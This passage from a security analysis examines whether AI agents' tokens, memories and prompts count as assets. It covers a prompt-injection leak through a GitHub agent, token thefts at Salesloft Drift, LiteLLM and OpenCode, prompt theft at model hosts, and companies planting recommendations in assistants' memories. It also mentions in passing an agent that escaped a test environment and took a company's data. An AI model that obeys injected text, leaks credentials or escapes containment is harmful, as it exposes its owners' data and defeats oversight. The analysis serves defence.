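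How well GitHub's protections work depends on which step of an attack they control. The agent can't normally write to a repository. Its software saves the proposed comment, a second AI agent checks it for leaked secrets and malicious code, and a separate job with write permission then posts it. This separation would stop a compromised agent from directly altering the code. But the attacker in GitLost needed the agent only to read a file and propose a comment, and commenting was part of its job. The second agent may not recognize a README without passwords as a leaked secret.

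GitHub also disables tags, removes links to untrusted sites and strips hidden control characters from the text of an issue before passing it to the agent. A request in ordinary English contains none of these, so this filtering does not change it.

GitHub's filter on authors is more directly relevant. On public repositories, it by default shows the agent only content that comes from the repository's owners, members or collaborators, or that has otherwise earned trust, for example by being merged into the main code. An exploitable workflow therefore presumably either runs with a weaker setting or receives the stranger's text by a route the filter doesn't cover. Weaker settings are not unusual, since a workflow that sorts bug reports from the public has to see them, and GitHub tells operators how to switch the filter off for that purpose. The filter can also restrict which repositories the agent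 sees, but it allows every repository the token can open unless the operator specifies some. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* adds that filtering can only narrow the access a token gives.

| Limit | Effect on a leak like GitLost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Token bound to one recipient | None, because GitHub is the right recipient | Any misuse within GitHub |
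| No direct write access for the agent | None if the agent may still propose public comments | The agent reads and repeats anything its token opens |
| Token that covers only the public repository | Prevents it | Misleading or abusive comments on public issues |
| Filter that admits only trusted authors | Prevents it if strangers' text has no other way in | An attacker takes over a trusted account, or a colleague pastes in hostile text |
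| Human approval before posting | Prevents it if the reviewer recognises private material | A hurried reviewer approves the comment |

Narrowing the token is the most dependable of these, because it doesn't require a model or a reviewer to recognise an attack, but it can be awkward in practice. GitHub's *Compromised runners* warns that many types of token don't allow fine-grained access, and that the wrong type can grant far more than its owner intended. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, Noma recommends giving agents the minimum permissions they need and restricting what they can post publicly. The second measure is useful when an agent has to keep its access to private material.

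### What revoking the token would have saved

If the organisation had revoked the agent's token before the agent used it, the private file would have stayed private, because the agent needed a working token to read the file from its repository. The answer to the revocation question is therefore no. The same is true at Tymshare, where the bills would have survived if the engineers had withdrawn the licence in time. Both cases support only the weaker claim.

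Nobody stole the token in GitLost, so revoking it and issuing a new one with the same permissions, as teams usually do after a theft, would achieve almost nothing. The next hostile issue could make the agent use the new token in the same way. The team has to reduce what the token covers or change what the agent reads and where it can publish.

An exposure map could have shown the danger in advance, but only if it had an edge to the agent from people who can write to it, a kind of edge that BloodHound's extension lacks. With that edge, the map would show that the stranger can reach every repository the agent's token can read, not only the public one.

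One could reply that the attacker did alter something belonging to the agent, its context. SecurityWeek quotes Noma as saying that an agent's context window "is also its attack surface". If context is part of an agent's contents, and the attacker put hostile instructions in it, perhaps the agent was a target after all.

Noma's statement is correct, but an attack surface isn't necessarily an asset, because an attacker may use it only to reach something else. The workflow existed to put strangers' text into the agent's context, so that text did the organisation no harm just by being there. If the token had been revoked, the hostile issue would still have been in the context, but the agent would have had no private file to publish. A later run would be affected only if it read the issue again or loaded something saved from the first run.

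The reply is stronger when hostile text leads an agent to give its user bad advice, because that harm doesn't depend on any other system. The accuracy of the agent's context is then worth protecting for its own sake. GitLost is not an example of this, because the attacker altered the context only to get a file from somewhere else.

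## Many credentials in one place: the Salesloft Drift thefts and later breaches

Unlike the GitLost attacker, who never held the agent's token, thieves in August 2025 stole tokens from Salesloft, whose product Drift is a chat agent for sales teams. They used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records.

### Why agents collect credentials

An agent needs a credential for each service it works with. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that looks after a company's cloud systems. It reads performance figures from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens a ticket if something looks wrong and alerts the engineer on call through Slack. Such an agent usually holds four long-lived credentials. Each may be reasonably narrow, but anyone who takes over the agent gets all four. An agent's needs also change from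 task to task, so administrators tend to grant in advance everything it might need.

A sales agent that files visitors' details in Salesforce at night has to renew its access with nobody there to sign in, so its credentials last a long time. Companies leave makers' credentials in Copilot Studio agents for the same reason.

A vendor that runs an agent for many customers keeps a set of tokens for each of them. A customer that connected Drift to Salesforce saw one connection on its list of approved applications, but Salesloft held the tokens for every customer's connection.

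### Ten days in August

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google advisory by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), describes the thefts. The thieves were active from August 8 until at least August 18. They used Drift's OAuth tokens to access one customer's Salesforce instance after another and exported large volumes of data, including support cases, accounts, user details and sales opportunities. They deleted the records of their export jobs, but Salesforce's logs remained intact, so customers could still see what data the thieves had requested.

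CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes Tyler McLellan, who co-wrote the advisory, on how the thieves reached so many customers. A single token stolen from Salesloft gave them access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift, so they didn't need to break into each customer separately.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of the Drift application's active access and refresh tokens. Google said the attacks stopped at that point.

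The August 26 advisory repeated Salesloft's statement that the thefts had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Google corrected this. The thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could open only accounts specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation. Google advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. It also revoked the email tokens, which had apparently stayed valid for about a week after the Salesforce tokens stopped working.

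Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is not a count of confirmed thefts. Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers", and 700 may well be small relative to its whole customer base.

### Keys inside the copied records

After copying the Salesforce records, the thieves searched what people had typed into them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores companies' data. Larsen and colleagues judge that collecting credentials was the main purpose of the campaign.

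An invented example shows how this affects an exposure map. A company connects Drift to Salesforce with a token that can read support cases. Months ago, an engineer pasted a cloud access key into one of those cases so a colleague could reproduce a fault. The key opens a storage area unconnected to Drift or Salesforce.

| | On a map drawn from the token's permissions | What a thief who has copied the cases can reach |
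|---|---|---|
| Before the company revokes the Drift token | Support cases | Support cases, cloud storage |
| After the company revokes it | Nothing | Cloud storage |

Salesforce's permission settings record which cases the token can read but not what the cases contain. The case leads to the cloud storage only because its text includes a key, so someone has to read the text and recognise the key to draw that edge on the map. Revoking the Drift token makes the map look as if nothing is exposed, but the key still opens the storage. Revoking credentials also can't recover the thief's copy of the cases.

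Google therefore advised customers to search their Salesforce records for secrets, as the thieves had done, then revoke and replace any they found and check whether someone had already used them. This is slow work, and the search has to cover everything the token could read unless the logs show that the thieves took less.

The extent of the harm from the second round is unclear. At the time of the advisory, Google's incident responders had not seen anyone use the harvested credentials in the cases they were investigating.

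The gap in the map also matters for agents unrelated to sales. If an agent reads a support case that contains a key, the key enters the agent's context and may end up in its logs or persistent memory. A map that lists only the credentials someone formally gave the agent would omit that key.

### LiteLLM, in March and again in October

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to many model providers, so an installation may hold keys to all of them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download packages. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched the machine it ran on for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables (settings where programs commonly keep their keys). It sent what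 it found to the attackers.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM affected people who had installed the program from PyPI, and each of their machines held its own small store of credentials. Some didn't know they had installed it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can install LiteLLM automatically. The attackers didn't break into a central store of customers' keys, and the company says the malicious versions didn't affect its hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-made package for servers. Hartman's explanation that the attack succeeded because LiteLLM concentrated long-lived credentials in a single location is therefore only partly right.

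Keeping credentials together did matter earlier in the attack, inside LiteLLM's own build system. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that all the steps for testing and publishing the software ran in one shared environment, which also held the publishing credentials as fixed secrets. One step used a security scanner called Trivy. They believe a compromised version of the scanner read the credentials, which the attackers then used to publish the malicious packages.

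Estimates of the damage vary. Hartman puts it at 500,000 corporate identities. Ofonagoro (2026) writes that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, though the headline, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, presents the exposure as certain. LiteLLM's notice lists who might be affected but gives no count.

The October compromise involved an agent's own credential more directly. LiteLLM had built an experimental platform for agents that propose changes to code on GitHub. Wang (2026) writes in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the platform used an OAuth token from the account of the person who owned the company's GitHub organisation. Nobody had narrowed the token's permissions, so an agent that only had to propose changes had a token that could control every repository.

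On May 27, someone at the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the platform's master key. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform and take the GitHub token. The attacker then collected more tokens, looking mainly for keys to model providers, and on October 21 published a malicious version of LiteLLM.

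Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz, a security company owned by Google, estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin's report came out on October 26.

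A good map would have shown most of this chain in May. The chain runs from the master key to the agent platform, then to the owner's token, the repositories and the published software. Each link is a route to something else, so the case is strong evidence for the weaker claim, that an agent matters because of what it gives access to. It is weak evidence on whether an agent's contents have value of their own, because the token is the only thing the attacker is known to have wanted from the platform.

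### OpenCode Console

OpenCode makes a coding agent and offers an optional hosted service called Console. A team saves its key for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in Console, which uses it on the team's behalf, so members can use the models without seeing the key. This keeps the key off members' laptops, but it puts many teams' keys in one place.

The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that an intruder reached one of OpenCode's older systems on the night of October 16. The next morning, OpenCode emailed the affected users, who made up 1.4% of Console users and had all linked an outside provider. The percentage doesn't include people who use only the agent, which keeps its keys on the user's machine. OpenCode hasn't said how many users were affected or how many keys the system held.

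The company said the keys "may have been exposed". Some users reported charges for usage they hadn't run, from a few hundred dollars to $1,700. These reports come from individuals on social media, but they are consistent with stolen provider keys, which let a thief run models at the owner's expense without breaking into anything else the owner has.

### Which other breaches belong here

OpenCode was one of at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed incidents in October 2026, according to *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026). *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) groups three disclosures from the end of that month and the start of November. One, Northflank's, is also among the nine. The three differ a good deal.

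The breach at WorkOS, which sells login software, doesn't belong among the credential thefts. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes the loss as limited to data from its sales and support systems, such as contact details and excerpts from customer conversations. The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment, and the researcher said the data had since been deleted. The company still replaced the credentials of the services connected to the tool, which seems prudent.

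Northflank, which hosts other companies' software, is a closer match. Northflank's *Status Page* (2026) told all users on October 30 to assume that the intruder had decrypted their environment variables. Several users confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. But Northflank hosts software of every kind, so it would have had a store of secrets even without any agents.

Too little is known about the incident at Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs and AI workflows, to draw conclusions from it. When Read and McCarthy added it to their list on November 2, they noted that the company had not yet shared technical details.

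The breach at Railway, another hosting company, gives a better idea of the scale. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, state that an attacker decrypted some customers' variables in at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. According to the company, the thieves then used customers' keys to run up $740,000 in charges for AI services (eSecurity Planet, *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges*, 2026).

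### Would any integration hub have failed in the same way?

The thieves took tokens from the company that ran Drift, an AI agent, and presented them directly to Salesforce. News reports covered the thefts as an AI story, but nothing in Google's account involves deceiving a model, whether by hiding instructions in a chat or by persuading the agent to reveal something. The thefts could have happened the same way if Drift had been a meeting-booking tool and the company had stored the same tokens in the same place.

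A very similar attack has happened without an agent. Qubole is a data-processing platform whose customers give its Amazon account access to parts of their own. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how an attacker used credentials from a Qubole account to enter several customers' cloud systems between October 14 and October 26, 2026. The attacker copied data, gathered secrets and tested further credentials they found. The Drift attacker also used one supplier's credentials to enter many customers' systems, then looked for more credentials.

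The objection therefore holds against anyone who uses Drift to show that agents fail in a new way. The Drift thefts are evidence about stores of tokens. Agents are relevant because they give companies a reason to build more of these stores and put more tokens in each. A meeting scheduler needs access to a calendar and perhaps an email account, whereas Hartman's cloud agent needs four services and a general office assistant could easily need ten. It is hard to say how much agents have increased the number of stores, since none of these sources measures it.

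One difference is that thieves in several of the 2026 breaches went for keys to AI models, which they can use or resell immediately. OpenCode connected its breach to distillation, which means collecting huge numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model. Demand for AI keys makes any store of them more attractive to thieves, including one at an ordinary hosting company.

### Revoking the right credentials in time

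Only the service that issued a credential can revoke it. The Hacker News points out that deleting a key from OpenCode Console doesn't revoke it, because the provider will still accept the thief's copy. A spending limit in Console doesn't help either, since the thief's requests don't pass through Console. The owner has to revoke the key at the provider, create a new one, update every program that used the old key, and check the bills for unauthorized requests.

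A company that does all this can still miss a credential. LiteLLM had correctly identified its exposed master key as needing to be revoked. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, reports that Zeabur, another hosting company, replaced credentials after a breach in August 2026 but overlooked its administrators' tokens. Those tokens had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. In October, an attacker with leaked internal credentials read about 3.2 million stored settings from 321,810 accounts. After its own October compromise, LiteLLM traced the tokens it believed the attacker could have accessed, but began revoking every token for its internal systems and vendors' platforms.

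Revoking stolen keys quickly also matters, though perhaps less in the first hour than one would expect. Read and McCarthy, who work for Wiz, followed two business customers' keys after a supplier's breach. Somebody tested both keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft, before most companies could have learned of it. For the next few days the thieves made only a few calls, apparently to check that the keys still worked. Heavy use of one key began after four days and reached about 800,000 calls over 30 hours before the key was shut off. Revoking that key on the third day would have avoided nearly all of the cost. However, two keys are a small sample, and a thief with a key to private data could do the damage in the first half hour.

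Credentials that expire automatically would reduce the dependence on fast and complete revocation. Hartman proposes a broker that gives an agent a separate token for each step. For example, the cloud agent would receive a token that can only read the performance figures and expires after 60 seconds. An attacker who took over the agent at that moment couldn't get into the database or Slack.

The proposal protects well against a compromised agent but less clearly against a breach like Drift's. The broker still needs some lasting authority over all four services to issue the short-lived tokens. Hartman separates the part that approves requests from the part that holds credentials, so that breaking into one doesn't give control of the other. But if the part that holds credentials stores long-lived keys, a thief who copies them can use them without approval. The broker helps most where a service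 can issue temporary tokens without a stored key.

### In what sense a store of tokens is an asset

If Salesloft and the other companies had revoked Drift's tokens before August 8, the thieves couldn't have read any Salesforce records or found the keys inside them. Earlier revocation would also have prevented the fraudulent AI charges, which later revocation can't undo. The answer to the revocation question is still no, regardless of the number of tokens.

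A store of tokens can nevertheless be worth protecting separately from the systems it gives access to, because revoking all the tokens is disruptive. Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace, Google switched off the connection between Drift and Workspace, and LiteLLM temporarily removed every account but one from its GitHub organisation. Losing a working set of connections therefore harms its owner, which is enough to make the set an asset. But this only weakly supports the stronger claim, because the harm comes from the owner's response and none of these thieves was trying to cause it.

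The store may also contain information besides tokens, such as which customer has connected which service. Revoking the tokens wouldn't remove that information from a thief's copy, just as it wouldn't recover the notes stolen from OpenClaw agents. But a list of connections is probably worth much less than a year of somebody's notes, and none of the companies reported a loss of this kind.

The better reason to treat the store as an asset is that doing so helps a customer see which tokens to revoke. If a Drift customer had drawn a map in July 2025, it might have shown an edge from Drift to the customer's own Salesforce account, but it would not have shown that one break-in at Salesloft could expose every customer's account at once. A customer can't see inside a supplier's systems, but it can map the supplier as a single node, with an edge for every token it has given that supplier. On August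 20, a customer with that map would have seen the email connection next to the Salesforce one and could have revoked both, eight days before Google's wider warning.

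## Theft of an agent's files and prompts: OpenClaw and the model-hosting firms

A thief can use an agent's notes just by reading them, whereas the Drift thieves had to use the tokens they stole to get anything from Salesforce. In 2026, malware copied the files of a personal agent called OpenClaw from one user's computer, and intruders copied prompts at companies that run AI models for other businesses.

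### What OpenClaw keeps on its owner's computer

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's own machine. It first appeared in November 2025 and has also been called Clawdbot and Moltbot. The Hacker News reported that it had more than 200,000 GitHub stars by mid-February 2026. Owners may let it use their email, cloud services or an employer's internal systems.

OpenClaw's configuration file holds a token for the gateway, which accepts requests to the agent, along with the owner's email address and the location of the agent's working folder. Another file holds two cryptographic keys that the device uses to sign messages and pair with other devices. Soul.md contains instructions on how the agent should behave and what limits it should observe. Memory files hold notes from earlier sessions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* mentions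 security specialists' concern that OpenClaw stores secrets in plain text, so a thief who copies those files can read them without a password.

### One infected computer in February 2026

Hudson Rock, a company that sells intelligence about stolen data, reported in February 2026 that an infostealer had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. An infostealer is malware that collects passwords and valuable files from a computer and sends them to its operator. Alon Gal, the company's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that this one was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf program that criminals have used since 2018.

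| What the malware took | What Hudson Rock thinks a thief could do with it | After the owner replaces the token and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway token | Connect to the agent remotely if its port is exposed, or pose as the owner's software in requests to the gateway | The token no longer works |
| Private device key | Sign messages as the owner's device, and perhaps reach encrypted logs or paired cloud services | Other devices should reject new signatures |
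| Behavioural instructions | Learn how the agent behaves and how much access it has | The thief still has them |
| Memory files | Read about the owner's activities, private messages and appointments | The thief still has them |

Only the first column describes something that Hudson Rock found. The company doesn't report that anyone used the token or the key. Connecting remotely would also have required the victim's computer to accept outside connections on the agent's port, and Hudson Rock doesn't say whether it did. That is plausible, since SecurityScorecard researchers had found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet.

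Hudson Rock also infers what the memory files contain. It says they "likely contain" daily logs, private messages and calendar events, because the stolen instructions told the agent to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. That is plausible, but OpenClaw was about three months old, and a recent user's agent might have written down very little. Hudson Rock also used its own AI system to assess how an attacker could combine the stolen files to take over the victim's digital identity. That assessment is a forecast of what a capable attacker might do, not evidence that one did it.

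How deliberate the theft was is unclear. Hudson Rock states that the malware had no module for OpenClaw, and that a broad routine searching for certain file types and folder names "inadvertently struck gold". But the company gives OpenClaw's folder as an example of the names the routine searched for. If that name was on the malware's list, somebody put it there, and the theft was less accidental than Hudson Rock's description implies. If the files matched only because of their type, the malware would have taken similar files from any other program. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that criminals "appear to be actively hunting" for OpenClaw's secrets, but one infection by general-purpose malware is not enough evidence for that claim.

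This is a single case, reported by a company that benefits when customers worry about stolen data. It shows that ordinary malware can pick up an agent's memory along with its credentials, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens or whether thieves want the memory.

### Eighteen agents at NEAR AI

Hudson Rock expected infostealer developers to add modules for agents' files, as they had for Chrome and Telegram. Its February report was too early to show whether they did. Thieves have since taken agents' contents by another method, and the clearest account comes from the company they broke into.

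NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on November 9, describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the software that runs models on the company's servers. The intruder moved from one server into other parts of the infrastructure and retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older version of the company's agent service. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys.

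This is better evidence than the OpenClaw case. NEAR AI had reason to play the incident down, yet it lists chat history among the data retrieved, so we don't have to guess what the files held. The company replaced all agent tokens and revoked the two exposed keys. It doesn't report that the intruder used any of the 18 agents to reach its owner's other accounts, but the intruder already had the owners' conversations. NEAR AI doesn't say whether the intruder wanted those conversations or took whatever was there.

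The intruder could also have seen users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in a confidential mode that uses special hardware to shield data from the server's operator. The hardware would not have prevented this because the flaw was in software running inside the protected area.

### What a model host receives

OpenClaw's files are on its owner's computer, but an agent that runs locally may still use a model hosted elsewhere. Each time it calls that model, it sends its context to the host. Security Arsenal, a security vendor, describes a decoy model server that received a request from a developer's coding agent. The request contained the conversation so far, file listings, working folder paths and a list of the tools the agent could use on the developer's machine.

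Each call usually repeats the whole conversation, so a thief can get much of it from a few requests. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls during a task, and each adds the same amount of text. The first request holds a twentieth of the final context and the last holds all of it, so a thief who copies one request at random gets slightly more than half on average. Deleting old text to save space would lower that figure, but one request could still contain several documents.

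### Bait in two million prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an attempt to find out who reads such requests. Between July and November 2026, Dragos, an industrial security company where HD Moore is chief research officer, sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique web link and fake credentials, including keys to an empty account in Amazon's cloud. Such bait is called a canary token. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so if anyone tried to use it, Dragos knew which prompt they had read and where it had sent that prompt.

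The results pointed to break-ins at three or more inference providers, the companies that host and run models. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the earliest began in mid-July and that none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, the thief took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred of the planted keys. The provider had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, so the thief was probably copying traffic as it arrived.

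Some stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't store the prompt after answering it. The flag doesn't protect against an intruder who copies requests as they arrive.

Dragos thinks the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too. This seems right for the October theft, since the bait travelled alongside ordinary requests and the thief took all of it. The thief is unlikely to have singled out the researchers.

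The thieves' aims are harder to establish. In the largest theft, they tested some of the keys within hours, searched the account for further secrets and tried to create new ways in. They behaved like the Drift thieves. But Dragos could detect only thieves who used the bait, so it would have missed anyone who read the prompts for contract terms or source code and ignored the keys. The experiment therefore gives a minimum number of breaches and can't show whether most thieves wanted credentials.

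### Readers who did not break in

Some of the people who used the bait got it without hacking anything. On one marketplace for AI services, sellers offered models at the lowest prices and logged the prompts they received. One seller, apparently working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. One key this seller tested had reached the marketplace through a different company, which was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers.

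A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those whose senders had asked for no data collection or no retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a notice from MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, that gives an innocent explanation for similar behaviour. MiniMax wrote that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them and automatically visited some of them. It has switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed, and says the requests it checked showed no sign that outsiders had obtained prompts or answers.

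An automatic security check is much less serious than a thief trying passwords. Even so, a customer who had asked a provider to retain nothing would probably not have expected it to keep a log of links from the prompt.

### How many people lost prompts

Nobody has published a figure for the scale of the three breaches. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many hosts, announced on November 22 in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints. Each endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. Some of the 125 lost the label only as a precaution, so the number doesn't measure the extent of the thefts. OpenRouter said it had notified all potentially affected customers but didn't say how many there were. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

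The three providers OpenRouter dropped may be the three that Dragos found had been breached, but neither company has confirmed this. Dragos didn't name the breached firms, and by December 1 OpenRouter hadn't named the ones it removed. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, names three companies as the ones removed, but qualifies the claim with "apparently" and cites a social media post as the source.

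Together AI's *Security event* (2026) confirms that the company lost some of the prompts that customers sent to one of its services in June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that the company had saved samples of prompts in a private store for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then included a credential for that store in code it published on GitHub, and an outsider used the credential to download the samples. The samples contained five decoy credentials from security researchers, but that doesn't settle whether Together was one of Dragos's three.

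People can also have their prompts exposed through a host they have never dealt with. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that a breach at Fireworks AI, another host, exposed some chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a notes and documents program. A Notion user might reasonably have included Notion but not Fireworks on an exposure map.

### What new keys would not recover

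If the OpenClaw owner had replaced the gateway token and device keys before anyone used them, the thief would still have had the memory files. The chat histories would likewise still have been taken if NEAR AI had replaced its agents' tokens in time. These are the first incidents so far where the answer to the revocation question is yes. That answer assumes that OpenClaw's memory files held something private, which Hudson Rock only inferred, and it relies on NEAR AI's own account of its incident.

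Theft from the hosting firms is harder to classify as a case of a stolen key. At Together, revoking one credential in time would have kept the prompts safe, but that credential belonged to Together. Even if a customer had revoked every key its own agent held, the outsider would still have downloaded the prompts.

The agent uses the model host, but the attacker didn't reach the host through the agent. The attacker started at the host and read the agent's context there. An access graph usually has an edge from the agent to the model service. To show these thefts, it also needs an edge from the host to the context it can read, and another from each company that forwards the request. The Hacker News reports that Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it couldn't identify, so a customer may not be able to draw all of these edges.

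Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to certain of those models as exposed, and to search their prompts for keys, passwords and private links. Google gave Drift's customers similar instructions after the token thefts. These steps can limit the harm from exposed credentials, but no comparable remedy exists for an exposed salary or diagnosis.

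The thieves whose behaviour anyone observed were mostly after credentials, and none of this evidence shows that attackers chose these agents for their notes and conversations. The stronger claim still has little support if "target" means something attackers deliberately seek. But losing an asset harms its owner whatever the thief intended, so the NEAR AI case is enough reason to include chat histories on an exposure map.

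### Perhaps the memory is only a copy

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no reason to map an agent's memory separately. The notes came from the owner's mail, calendar and files, which a competent map already includes. An intruder who has copied the mailbox gains little from a summary of the same mail. The summary may even be less useful than the original, since it leaves out detail and the agent may have misunderstood something.

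This objection has some force for an agent with access to one mailbox and only a few notes about it. But security teams don't normally ignore copies. A backup of a customer database adds no new information, but a thief who steals it still gets all the customers' details. An agent's memory also puts information in a second place, often with weaker protection, and the infostealer could copy notes about the victim's mail without the mail password.

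The memory also combines information that the owner keeps in separate accounts. Mail, a work calendar and private messages may each require a separate login, but an agent that uses all three may write what it learns into one folder. A thief who copies that folder would not have to get into each account to learn the same things. The agent may also record conclusions that none of the originals contains. For example, it could note that the owner is seriously ill after seeing a series of medical appointments in the calendar and a message to a manager about reduced hours.

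An agent's notes can also outlast their sources. Suppose a company deletes email after 90 days, and an employee's agent has spent a year saving a few lines about each important message. For roughly the first nine months of that year, the notes may be the only record left on the employee's side. If the company maps only the mailbox, it will miss what an intruder could learn about those months. Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox wouldn't delete the notes.

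Prompts can also outlast their purpose. Together's samples were still in its private store after the models had answered the requests. The Hacker News also reports that one large American provider was still visiting a link more than two months after Dragos had included it in a single request. In another case, somebody posted a link in a Chinese workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of that link, so whoever posted it must have had a saved copy of the prompt.

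How much an agent's memory adds to what a compromise exposes therefore depends on what it collects and how long it keeps it, both of which a team can check. If the originals still exist and the same people can read both, the memory adds a second place to protect but little new information. If the company has deleted the originals, or the memory combines accounts that different people control, it needs its own entry in the asset map. Someone can also change the memory so that it no longer matches its source, as researchers did with OpenClaw's memory in the WhisperBench experiments. An intact mailbox would not reveal the change unless someone compared it with the memory.

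## Companies that planted recommendations in assistants' memories

Someone can change what an AI assistant remembers without using malware or breaking in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were trying to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons, which readers click to have ChatGPT, Copilot or another assistant summarise an article. Some of the links behind these buttons also contained an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. It is a form of memory poisoning, which MITRE includes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

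A chat assistant with a memory is a limited kind of agent. It may have no access to anyone's mail or files, but it can use a tool to save notes for later conversations.

### Fifty requests in sixty days

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct attempts to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. These came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and recipe sites. One of the companies sold security products. Most of the examples Microsoft published are requests for the assistant to treat a website as an authority on its subject. In the most aggressive attempts, companies tried to put whole passages of marketing copy into the memory.

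Microsoft found that all of the attempts came from real businesses, not hackers or scammers. It traced the trend to free, ready-made tools, including website plugins, whose makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a website to appear higher in search results. A company that installed such a plugin may have thought of it as marketing, without considering that it was tampering with its readers' data.

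According to Search Engine Land, bloggers wanted summary buttons because readers were already taking articles to ChatGPT and asking their later questions there. A button at least kept the site's name attached to the summary. Many of these buttons may only request a summary, which doesn't poison the assistant's memory.

Microsoft counted distinct requests, so its count gives little indication of how many people received or clicked them. Its sample would also miss any button whose link never appeared in an email. Microsoft doesn't say how many AI-related links it reviewed, so readers can't calculate what share contained memory requests. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly gives the number of companies as "over 50".

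### From one click to a later answer

Most major assistants accept links that open a chat with a request already filled in. When a reader clicks one of the companies' buttons, the assistant receives the company's text as if the reader had typed it. It summarises the article, as the reader expected, and if it also carries out the rest of the request, it saves a note that the company is a trusted source.

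Weeks later, when the user has probably forgotten the button, they might ask which accounting software to buy. The saved note enters the context along with the question, and the model may treat it as the user's own preference and favour that company.

The assistant's memory now contains a preference the user never expressed, even if the company is a good source on its subject. The assistant will keep using that preference in conversations unrelated to the article.

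In GitLost, the stranger's instructions were in an issue that the agent had to read, whereas the companies' instructions arrive where the user's own instructions normally do. Microsoft's protections include separating users' instructions from outside content, which is presumably harder when that content looks like an instruction from the user. Asking the user to confirm each new memory would help more, if the user reads the question.

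### The demonstrations of 2024

Researchers had planted memories in ChatGPT soon after OpenAI introduced its memory feature. *ChatGPT*, a May 2024 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, showed that material from outsiders could create false memories, which ChatGPT then used in new conversations. The attack worked through a document from a connected drive or an uploaded image, but less reliably through web pages, apparently because OpenAI had added some protection there. Rehberger could also plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones.

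OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and didn't consider it a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, because the attack damaged the integrity of the user's stored memories and of every later conversation.

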